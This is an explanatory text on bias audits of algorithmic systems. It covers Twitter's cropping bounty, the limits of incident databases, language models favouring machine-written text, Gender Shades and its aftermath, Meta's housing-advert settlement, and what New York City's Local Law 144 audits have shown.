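In October 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's picture-cropping software didn't treat everyone equally. The company's own tests confirmed this, and in 2021 it began showing ordinary pictures uncropped. That August, it offered prizes to anyone who could find further harms. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the contest as the first of its kind.

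The winner altered faces step by step and showed that the software favoured slim, young, feminine and light-skinned ones. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair and favoured English over Arabic script in memes. They also found that it favoured emojis with lighter skin, a bias few auditors would have thought to test for.

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objects that Twitter opened only a fairly unimportant algorithm, which outsiders could already test by posting pictures, and offered just $7,000 in prizes. Twitter did not open the systems that choose what content and adverts users see. Organisers have since applied the idea to language models, including at the hacking conference DEF CON, according to *WeAudit* (2025). The paper presents a tool for audits by ordinary users and notes that they often find harmful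 biases in image generators that expert auditors miss.

Users have another advantage when a system adapts to each person. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that audits based on simulated prompts can miss harms that arise from a person's real interactions with the system.

People don't always recognise a stereotype as a problem. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 American adults to look at pairs of their dilemmas and say which needed review more urgently. People who saw the same pair agreed only 53% of the time. In one dilemma, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, and another thought it "definitely fits". Participants gave the lowest priority overall to dilemmas about gender, even some in which every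 non-binary character had made the same choice. Auditors can use a crowd to find possible biases and to show that people disagree, but its votes can't establish that a portrayal is harmless.

Complaints reveal bias best when people can compare how the system treats them with how it treats others. Twitter's users could upload a picture of two faces and see which one the crop kept. A Dutch student under investigation saw only her own case, and the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years. A deployer should therefore tell people that software assessed them and let them report what seemed wrong and, if they wish, which group they belong to. It should record the system's version with each complaint and send a copy to the outside auditor, who can look for patterns that no single complainant could see.

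### Why incident counts are not rates

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the news. An auditor can search them for failures of similar systems and test for those. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. The totals are much harder to interpret, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, because they mix three quantities:

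$$\text{reports} = \text{uses of the system} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose reports of biased hiring software rise from 20 to 60 in a year, while employers use the software four times as much and journalists cover twice as large a share of the cases. If harm per use had stayed the same, reports would have risen eightfold. They only tripled, so harm per use fell by more than half.

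Entries also differ in how many people they cover. When Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000, because a few of the entries each described many people.

Many people harmed by AI never appear in incident databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media, which favor surprising and controversial stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) is based on 1,331 cases about children, none of which includes a child's own account.

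Ordinary discrimination is especially easy to miss. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that incident databases define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up gradually rarely qualifies. If a lender turns down 4% more of one group, there is no single event to report. Compulsory reporting may not help outsiders much either. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities but, according to Mengesha and colleagues, doesn't require anyone to pool or publish the reports.

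### The preference for machine-written text

Some biases have no obvious connection to a protected group. In a study published in 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models prefer text written by language models. They used 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries, each with a version written by a person and versions written by five models. The same five models then chose between the human version and a model's version, seeing each pair in both orders.

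Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results. On average, the models chose the machine-written version about 78% of the time for products, 61% for abstracts and 63% for films. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. Human judges chose those descriptions only 36% of the time, so better writing probably doesn't explain the whole preference.

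The models didn't noticeably favour their own text. They chose it 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicts (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). A deployer therefore can't count on removing the general preference by switching to another company's model. One possible cause, which Żatuchin cites from earlier work, is that models give higher scores to predictable wording, whoever wrote it.

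The preference doesn't extend to every kind of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models that compared literary texts without knowing the authors chose the AI version 49.7% of the time. Correct author labels reduced this to 39.6%, and swapped labels, which credited the AI text to a human, raised it to 62.7%. The effect of a label can also depend on the model. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that Claude scored a text higher when its label credited a rival company's model, while Gemini scored it lower.

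No discrimination law protects people for writing their own cover letters. But if older applicants use chatbots less, a screener that scores chatbot-written letters higher would put them at a disadvantage, even without data on their age. An auditor can test whether a particular screener does this.

### From a suspicion to a permanent test

Suppose an applicant complains that a screener rejected her letter and then accepted a chatbot's rewrite of it. The auditor could proceed as follows:

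1. Turn the complaint into a question that a count can answer. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. Here she might ask how many applicants with self-written letters the screener rejects each month who would have advanced with a rewrite.
2. Try to reproduce it cheaply. She runs both letters several times, to see whether the difference exceeds the noise floor, and then tries a few dozen others. She can change her idea freely at this stage, because none of these results will count as confirmation.
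3. Write down the real test before collecting anything new, including the smallest gap that matters and every other suspicion under test. If the two versions get different answers in 12% of pairs, she needs about 375 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap.
4. Run it on letters from new people, with rewrites by models from at least two companies and no labels or filenames that reveal the author. Somebody should check that the rewrites add no qualifications. She also plants a known preference, to confirm that the test would find one, and includes pairs that differ only in their line breaks, where it should find nothing.
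5. Find out whether the difference is a fault and who loses by it. If recruiters who don't know the authors also prefer the rewrites, the screener may be responding to clarity, which matters more for a press officer than for a warehouse worker. Applicants can say whether they used a chatbot, and she can compare the answers across protected groups.
6. Keep the confirmed test. Software engineers call this a regression test, and the deployer should add it to the tests it already repeats after every change to the system.

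The auditor should keep some of the pairs secret from the developer. She also needs to replace some every year, because chatbots' style changes and old test letters end up in training data.

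## Reporting findings and getting faults corrected

An auditor who has confirmed a bias usually can't remove it herself, so she has to use her report to persuade a company, a regulator or a court to act. Diakopoulos argues that a company that can't fault the auditor's methods has less room to dispute what a finding means. The report should give both hostile and sympathetic readers enough detail to check the auditor's work.

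### What the report should contain

Suppose she has examined three months of a résumé screener's decisions, in which it advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The first page of her report could give:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Résumé screener, model version 3.2, cutoff score 0.5 |
| Dates | Decisions from 1 March to 31 May 2026 |
| Data and access | The employer's decision logs, with 300 decisions rerun on the auditor's copy; no access to the model's weights |
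| Groups | Men and women; too few disabled applicants to compare |
| Result | Women's impact ratio 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88), a shortfall of 100 women |
| Missing data | Another 150 applicants gave no sex, and the screener advanced 75 of them; depending on who they were, the ratio is between 0.70 and 0.95 |
| Not examined | Applicants whom an earlier filter removed; interviews; final hiring decisions |
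| Recheck | After any change to the model, the cutoff or where the employer advertises, and by 31 May 2027 at the latest |

Without the entry on what the auditor didn't examine, the employer could quote her result as if it covered the whole hiring process. The recheck entry sets when the result expires. Liu, who studied the Cook County property assessments, would base this on changes in the market instead of a fixed date.

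The rest of the report should include the test plan, the number of comparisons, the code, and as much of the data as privacy allows. It should also name the likely cause of each fault and who can fix it. An employer can change a cutoff, for example, but only the provider can retrain a rented model.

The people with the power to act may not read a technical paper. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) condenses a long academic study of Facebook's advertising into an explainer for legal advocates and enforcement agencies. An auditor who wants a regulator to use her findings could write a similar explainer.

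### When to tell the company and when to publish

An auditor can tell only the company, tell the company and publish later, or publish at once.

Reporting a fault privately lets a company fix it without embarrassment, and some companies won't grant auditors access on any other terms. It suits small faults that the company can correct quickly. But if the auditor never publishes, outsiders can't check the correction, rejected applicants don't learn that they may have grounds for a complaint, and other companies with the same fault don't hear about it.

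Delayed publication comes from computer security, where researchers report a flaw, set a deadline, and publish when it passes. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, followed a similar procedure. The companies (IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which makes Face++) received the paper on 19 December 2017 with the company names removed. The named results became public 52 days later, and IBM had new figures ready to publish alongside them. Advance notice also lets a company point out an auditor's mistakes before publication.

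Auditors usually have less reason to delay publishing than security researchers do. Security researchers keep a flaw secret because criminals could exploit it, but few people could exploit the news that a screener marks down women, and more women are rejected every week the auditor waits. A long delay makes more sense when publication could do harm, for instance if the report contains prompts that reliably make a chatbot produce hateful text. Even then, the auditor can publish the finding and withhold the prompts.

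Immediate publication is easiest to defend when people are losing jobs or benefits and could challenge the decisions if they knew about the fault, or when the company has already ignored a warning. The risk is that the auditor has made an error that someone with access to internal data would have caught. When the maker of the health algorithm confirmed Obermeyer and colleagues' result on its own data, the finding became much harder to dismiss.

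For most bias audits, giving the company notice with a fixed deadline of a month or two seems the best compromise. The auditor should save dated copies of the system's outputs before sending the notice, because the company may then change the system and say it can't reproduce the fault.

### What happened after Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru found that the software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7% of the time. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was never above 0.8%. A follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), reran the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between darker-skinned women and the group each product served best:

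| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies named in the audit had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, hardly changed. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, since none would want to be the last to improve.

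The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved too. The researchers also chose them for particular reasons, Amazon because it was promoting its software to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. The named companies might have updated their products without the audit, although it probably influenced which errors they worked on.

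IBM's retest shows why a report has to state its confidence thresholds. IBM announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while the follow-up found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

A later test suggests that the companies may have corrected only what the auditors had measured. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested Microsoft's, Amazon's and Clarifai's software on photographs of 80 celebrities. When the software classified gender, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, both of which earlier audits had named. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no public audit had covered. But when the software estimated age, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon.

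Amazon's software put only 58% of faces within eight years of the right age. There were no earlier figures for age, so the gap with other tasks could reflect neglect or a harder task. With 20 celebrities in each group, a few unusual faces could also shift the result. The study is still a good reason to retest tasks the original audit left out.

Raji and colleagues also object that a more accurate gender classifier may not be worth having. It still excludes people who are neither men nor women, and police or immigration authorities can use accurate face analysis against the groups it once failed to recognise. Sometimes the better correction is to withdraw the product. During the protests over police racism in June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to police. The audits had helped make the case for these decisions, but the companies seem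 to have acted when they did because of the protests.

### Facebook's adverts, from outside tests to a settlement

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, Facebook limited how advertisers could target housing adverts. The limits did not cover Facebook's own choices about which users saw each advert.

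Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought adverts on Facebook to see whom the platform would show them to. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), they found that Facebook could show an advert to a skewed audience even when the advertiser had targeted a highly inclusive one. The skew depended on the advert's content and budget.

Facebook runs an auction each time it has space for an advert, and the advert with the highest total value wins:

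$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated chance that the user responds} + \text{quality score}$$

If the software predicts that men are more likely to click on an advert for mechanics, the advert wins more of the auctions to be shown to men. Competition between advertisers can also skew the audience. Liu cites a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which a gender-neutral job advert reached fewer women because other advertisers had driven up the price of reaching them.

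The US housing department had filed a complaint in August 2018, before the study came out, so the research didn't start the government's case. It did show that limiting the targeting options would not be enough. The complaint led to the lawsuit that Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled in June 2022. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing advert with the people who could have seen it:

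$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\text{groups}} \left| \text{eligible share} - \text{actual share} \right|$$

The eligible share is a group's share of all the adverts that Meta showed to the chosen audience in the previous 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of an advert's views and women receive 60%, each group's share is off by 10 percentage points. The variance is half the sum of those two gaps, or 10%. To remove the variance, one view in ten would have to go to a man instead of a woman. The system checks the variance while the advert runs and raises or lowers the bid for different users to reduce it.

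Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the government agreed, and Meta paid the firm to carry out the four-monthly reviews. Besides the 10% limits described earlier, the settlement had a stricter limit of 5%. At least 61.0% of adverts with more than 1,000 views had to meet this limit for estimated race. Guidehouse reported that 68.8% did from May to August 2024, so Meta passed even though nearly a third of these adverts exceeded the 5% limit.

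The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to explain any missed target and say how it would meet it next time. After two misses in a row, the government could begin a dispute process that might end in court. The agreement ran for four years, until June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the last covering results to August 2024.

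### An independent test of Meta's correction

Guidehouse checked Meta's arithmetic using Meta's own totals. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the correction from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) by buying each advert twice. They labelled one copy as a housing advert, which switched the correction on, and left the other unlabelled. They used adverts for hair products, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services because Meta might have rejected a real housing advert without the label. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for a day.

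The researchers compared Black and white users in 18 of the 36 pairs. In all 18, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. In the other 18 pairs, they compared men and women, and the variance was under 5% in 15 of these even without the correction.

The result for race is partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected adverts, which makes those adverts look close to the target. But adverts for products as different as hair care and golf also ended up with similar audiences, which would be unlikely if the correction did nothing.

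On average, the corrected adverts reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost the advertiser 12.0% more. The researchers looked more closely at the hair product advert, which they expected to go mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of it after the correction, which is called levelling down. The settlement didn't forbid this. The two copies of each advert went to different random samples of people to stop them from bidding against each other, so some of the difference in any one pair could be due to chance or to competing advertisers.

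Imana and colleagues also found two weaknesses in the settlement's targets:

- **They count views, not people.** An advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.
- **They count every advert equally, whatever its size.** In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. If housing adverts follow the same pattern, Meta could leave the largest 19% uncorrected and still meet its 81% target for race. The researchers don't claim that it did, but they recommend separate targets for small and large adverts.

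Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where no legal target applied. When the hair product advert was labelled as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. The share was 55% to 60% when it was labelled as a job or credit advert, and 60% to 65% when it had no label. This suggests that the legal targets made a difference, although the evidence comes from only one advert and three audiences.

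The researchers also tested a simpler correction, splitting the $20 into four campaigns of $5, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. However, they used voter records that state each person's race, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that platforms don't let US advertisers target housing, job or credit adverts by demographic group. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for advertisers, but it would have to estimate race from surnames and postcodes, which would probably make the method less accurate.

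### European decisions on job adverts

The US settlement covered housing, while job adverts came under scrutiny in Europe. As a test, the campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook and recorded who saw them. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that 79% of the people who saw the group's adverts for pre-school jobs were women.

Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights foundation took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025, the institute ruled that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex, meaning a neutral practice had put one sex at a disadvantage. The institute said Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). Later that year, France's Defender of Rights, a public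 anti-discrimination authority, reached a similar conclusion in a case that also relied on Global Witness's tests.

The Dutch institute's rulings aren't legally binding, so the decision had less force than the US settlement, which included numerical targets and court oversight. But it made the company responsible for looking for bias, whereas the US case had required years of investigation by outsiders and the government.

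### Checking that a correction worked

A legal settlement can require a company to have a new system checked before it is used. SafeRent Solutions sells scores that US landlords use to choose tenants, and renters sued the company in Massachusetts, alleging discrimination. In the settlement, which the court approved on 20 November 2024, SafeRent agreed that a third party would validate any new screening score before use, according to Liu. This should stop the company from replacing a disputed score with an untested one. But a single validation can't detect later drift, and its value depends on what the validator tests, because a score could predict missed rent accurately and still lead landlords to reject far more applicants from one group.

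To check a correction, the auditor runs the original test on the old and new versions, which shows whether the fault she reported is gone. She then repeats the test with cases the developer hasn't seen, in case the developer fixed only the examples in her report. After the new version goes live, she checks real decisions, since the company may have updated one product or region and forgotten another.

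Failing to find a gap doesn't prove that the correction worked. If the new screener advances 50 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 12 percentage points in women's favour to 16 in men's, which still includes the original ten-point gap. If both groups' true rate is now 50%, the auditor needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that women are still more than five points behind.

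She also has to check how the gap closed. The employer could have raised the impact ratio from 0.8 to 1.0 by advancing ten fewer men in every 100, without helping any women. Or the correction could have moved the disparity elsewhere. Suppose the developer retrains the screener to give more weight to recent qualifications:

| Group | Advanced before | Advanced after |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
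| Women under 45 | 30 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Women aged 45 and over | 10 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| All women | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Women's overall impact ratio is now 1.0, but older women do worse than before. An auditor who repeated only the comparison between men and women would approve the correction. Something similar happened in Amsterdam, where adjusting the welfare model for nationality put full-time parents at a greater disadvantage. The retest should therefore cover every group and measure in the original audit, plus any other group the developer's changes are likely to affect.

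Correcting a system usually improves only future decisions. If the deployer has kept its logs, it can run past applications through the new version and contact the people whose results change. A lender could invite them to apply again, and an employer could consider them for the next vacancy.

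## Judging a published audit, and what audits required by law have achieved

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented attempt to require bias audits. Employers have to publish the results, so outsiders have been able to check the auditors' work as well as the tools.

### What New York's law requires

The law forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated tool to screen applicants, or to choose whom to promote, unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The city's rules, which accompany the law in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), set out what the auditor must calculate. For a tool that selects people, she reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, she replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

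$$\text{scoring rate} = \frac{\text{members of the group who score above the median of the whole sample}}{\text{all members of the group whom the tool scored}}$$

She does this for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of the two. The law doesn't require this for age or disability. Its categories come from the federal workforce report that the EEOC dropped in December 2026, so the city may eventually have to write its own categories.

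The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the figures for each group, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

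New York City's law does not require employers to act on what an audit finds, according to the city's guidance. The city illustrates its rules with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the 16 Hispanic men, 12 score above the median, compared with 3 of the 12 Asian women, whose impact ratio is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Discrimination law still applies, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces it.

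Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law covers a tool if they rely on its output alone, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. A score that counts for 40% of a decision is covered if two other criteria count for 30% each, but not if an interview also counts for 40%. The law doesn't cover tools that search for people who haven't applied, as recruiters do on LinkedIn.

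The rules on data are similarly loose. Several employers can pool their records, even for different kinds of job, and an employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data. The city lets the auditor decide what "statistically significant" means and sets no requirements for test data. The auditor may not infer anyone's race from a surname, so an employer that never asks applicants about race will tend to be audited on other employers' records or invented ones.

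### How few employers published anything

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may use no automated tool, or may have decided that theirs isn't covered. Others may be waiting for an auditor, may have put the audit where nobody would find it, or may have kept the results private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

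The penalties give employers little reason to publish an unfavorable audit. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 for each day of use, for a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Losing a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit with low ratios could help someone bring one. An employer whose tool does badly therefore has the strongest motive to decide that the law doesn't apply.

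Good published results are hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in an early set of audits collected by Wright's team were above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with worse figures may not have published them.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for a year and a half and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Some employers had posted a new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the earlier results. The researchers couldn't find a 2024 successor for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year the tool stays in use.

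In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of all ratios are low, a report with 30 ratios has about a 70% chance of containing at least one low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women.

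The larger problem was missing data, which limited what the figures could establish. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. Using the bounds described earlier, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. That share falls to 28% if the unclassified applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

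About one report in six used test data. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so that audit contained no information about the tool. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Three-quarters of the reports used real records, but readers often couldn't tell how many of those records came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools made by HireVue, a supplier of video interviews and assessments, and these audits seem to share results from the same analyses. The pooling rules may allow this, but a reader who treated the four audits as separate would count the same evidence four times.

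Auditors also differed in how they calculated impact ratios. The rules require them to divide by the rate of the most-selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Many reports also lacked basic facts. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, and in 62% they couldn't find the type of job.

Some auditors and suppliers still drew confident conclusions. One audit based entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear". Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

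### The state's review of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews the work of public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). No tribunal has ruled on these, and one company could account for several.

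Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. An expert could have spotted many of these from the published documents. The department could have turned to the city's technology office for that expertise but largely didn't.

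The department had relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with a complaint, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants who never learn that software scored them also wouldn't know to complain.

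The department replied that it saw no sign of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found. DLA Piper advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and carried out the HireVue audits with repeated results. Their figures from the review are more dependable than their forecasts of tougher enforcement, because such forecasts are good for their firms' business.

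The department has changed since then. Samuel Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The law firm tells companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October report in the newspaper The Chief. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The department could have read the audits critically from the beginning, and these changes will improve them only if it starts doing so.

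### Reading one audit closely

The reinsurance company Swiss Re has posted on its website an audit of software made by Phenom, a supplier of recruitment tools. Phenom's model gives each job application a "fit" score. Idiro Analytics' *Fit Score Gen 1 AEDT Audit Report* (2026) covers 12,468,736 applications for 260,985 job postings:

| Group | Applications | Scored above the median | Impact ratio |
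|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6,089,989 | 50.1% | 1.00 |
| Men | 5,595,169 | 48.5% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 3,310,669 | 53.3% | 1.00 |
| Black | 2,314,361 | 50.3% | 0.94 |
| Two or more races | 618,907 | 49.9% | 0.93 |
| Hispanic | 1,010,542 | 48.0% | 0.90 |
| White | 4,065,518 | 46.2% | 0.87 |

The lowest ratio for any combination of race and sex is 0.83, for white men. The audit is good by the standards of the 116 earlier ones. Idiro used real applications and self-reported race and sex, gave exact counts, and stated how many applicants it couldn't classify. The results are decent evidence that the model doesn't rank Black, Hispanic or female applicants far down the list across Phenom's customers as a whole.

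They are much weaker evidence of who gets an interview. Idiro counted an application as selected if its score was above the median for that posting. (The city's rules refer to the median of the whole sample, but comparing people who applied for the same job is more sensible.) About half the applications to any posting are above the median whatever the tool does, and few employers interview half of their applicants. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that passed 10% of Asian applicants would pass about 7.2% of white applicants. The same model would then have an impact ratio of 0.72 instead of 0.87.

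Readers can also learn almost nothing about a single employer from the pooled results. Suppose a company in the pool had 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants, and the tool placed 60% of the men and 40% of the women above the median. Women's impact ratio at that company would be 0.67, but its records would move the pooled ratio by less than 0.001. Opposite biases at two companies would cancel out. The pymetrics records showed how much pooling can hide in practice.

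Swiss Re's name doesn't appear in the audit. A reader can't tell whether the 12.5 million applications include Swiss Re's, or whether the company had used the tool before. So a reader can't confirm from the audit alone that the rules allow Swiss Re to rely on it.

Idiro left out the impact ratios for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, which the rules allow for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool this size, 2% is about 250,000 applications, far more than any statistical test needs. The rules still require the number of applicants and the scoring rate for each group left out, and the report gives neither. Another 984,640 applications had no usable answer about ethnicity. Subtracting these and the published groups from the total leaves about 164,000 applications, some of them from people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, whom the law doesn't list separately.

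Depending on how the applications with no usable answer are counted, the ratio for white applicants could be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.06. The date is also unclear. The report gives it as 02/12/2026, which means 12 February in the United States and 2 December in Ireland, where Idiro is based. This matters because an audit under this law expires after a year.

Idiro says it found "no evidence of algorithmic bias" and that the ratios are in line with the law's requirements. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so any ratio would be in line with it. Chance can't explain a gap of seven percentage points between Asian and white applicants across more than seven million applications. The gap may have a good explanation, such as a difference in qualifications, but Idiro reports no data on qualifications. The figures support the narrower claim that every ratio Idiro calculated was above 0.8 in the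 pooled data, at a median cutoff.

### Questions to ask of any published audit

1. **Whose applicants are in the data?** Look for the number that came from the employer you care about. If the audit doesn't give one, treat it as an audit of the supplier's average customer.
2. **Did the decisions really happen?** If the auditor used test data, find out who wrote the cases and whether the actual tool scored them.
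3. **Is the cutoff the one the employer uses?** A ratio at the median can hide a larger gap among the few people who get interviews.
4. **Did the auditor separate the jobs?** If she didn't, disparities in different jobs may have cancelled out.
5. **Who is missing?** Check the number of unclassified people, the groups too small to report, and characteristics such as age and disability that nobody measured.
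6. **Which version did the auditor test, and when?** An audit with no version number or dates for the data can't be matched to the system in use now.
7. **Who chose and paid the auditor, and could they have stopped publication?** An auditor who has never published a bad result may have had only good clients, but it is worth asking.
8. **Does the conclusion go further than the figures?** Words such as "passed", "fair" and "bias-free" almost always do.

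Few audits will do well on all eight. The first matters most to a job applicant, because someone applying to one company learns little from an average over hundreds of companies.

### What other laws require

Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell people when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The law therefore forbids discriminatory results that New York only requires employers to publish. But it doesn't require a bias audit, so rejected applicants have to find other evidence of discrimination.

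Colorado's 2024 AI act told deployers of high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess each system's impact every year, though they could do the assessment themselves. The legislature postponed the act and then replaced it with a law that drops the impact assessments. Self-assessments are no substitute for an outside audit, but they would have left records that an investigator could have requested to see what a company knew about its system.

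The EU's AI Act covers much more of a system's life than New York's law does. The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. If the system keeps learning after release, the developer must guard against biased feedback loops. The developer must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as people use it. Deployers must monitor the system too, and keep its logs for at least six months. These requirements come closer to the continuous monitoring needed to detect fairness drift than any of the American laws described here.

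However, the Act doesn't define a measure of bias or an acceptable gap. European standards bodies are drafting a standard for managing bias, prEN 18283. If the EU formally adopts it, developers who follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so its choice of measures could matter more than the wording of the Act. Developers of hiring and credit software also check their own compliance, without an outside auditor. The EU has delayed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so it is too early to judge their results.

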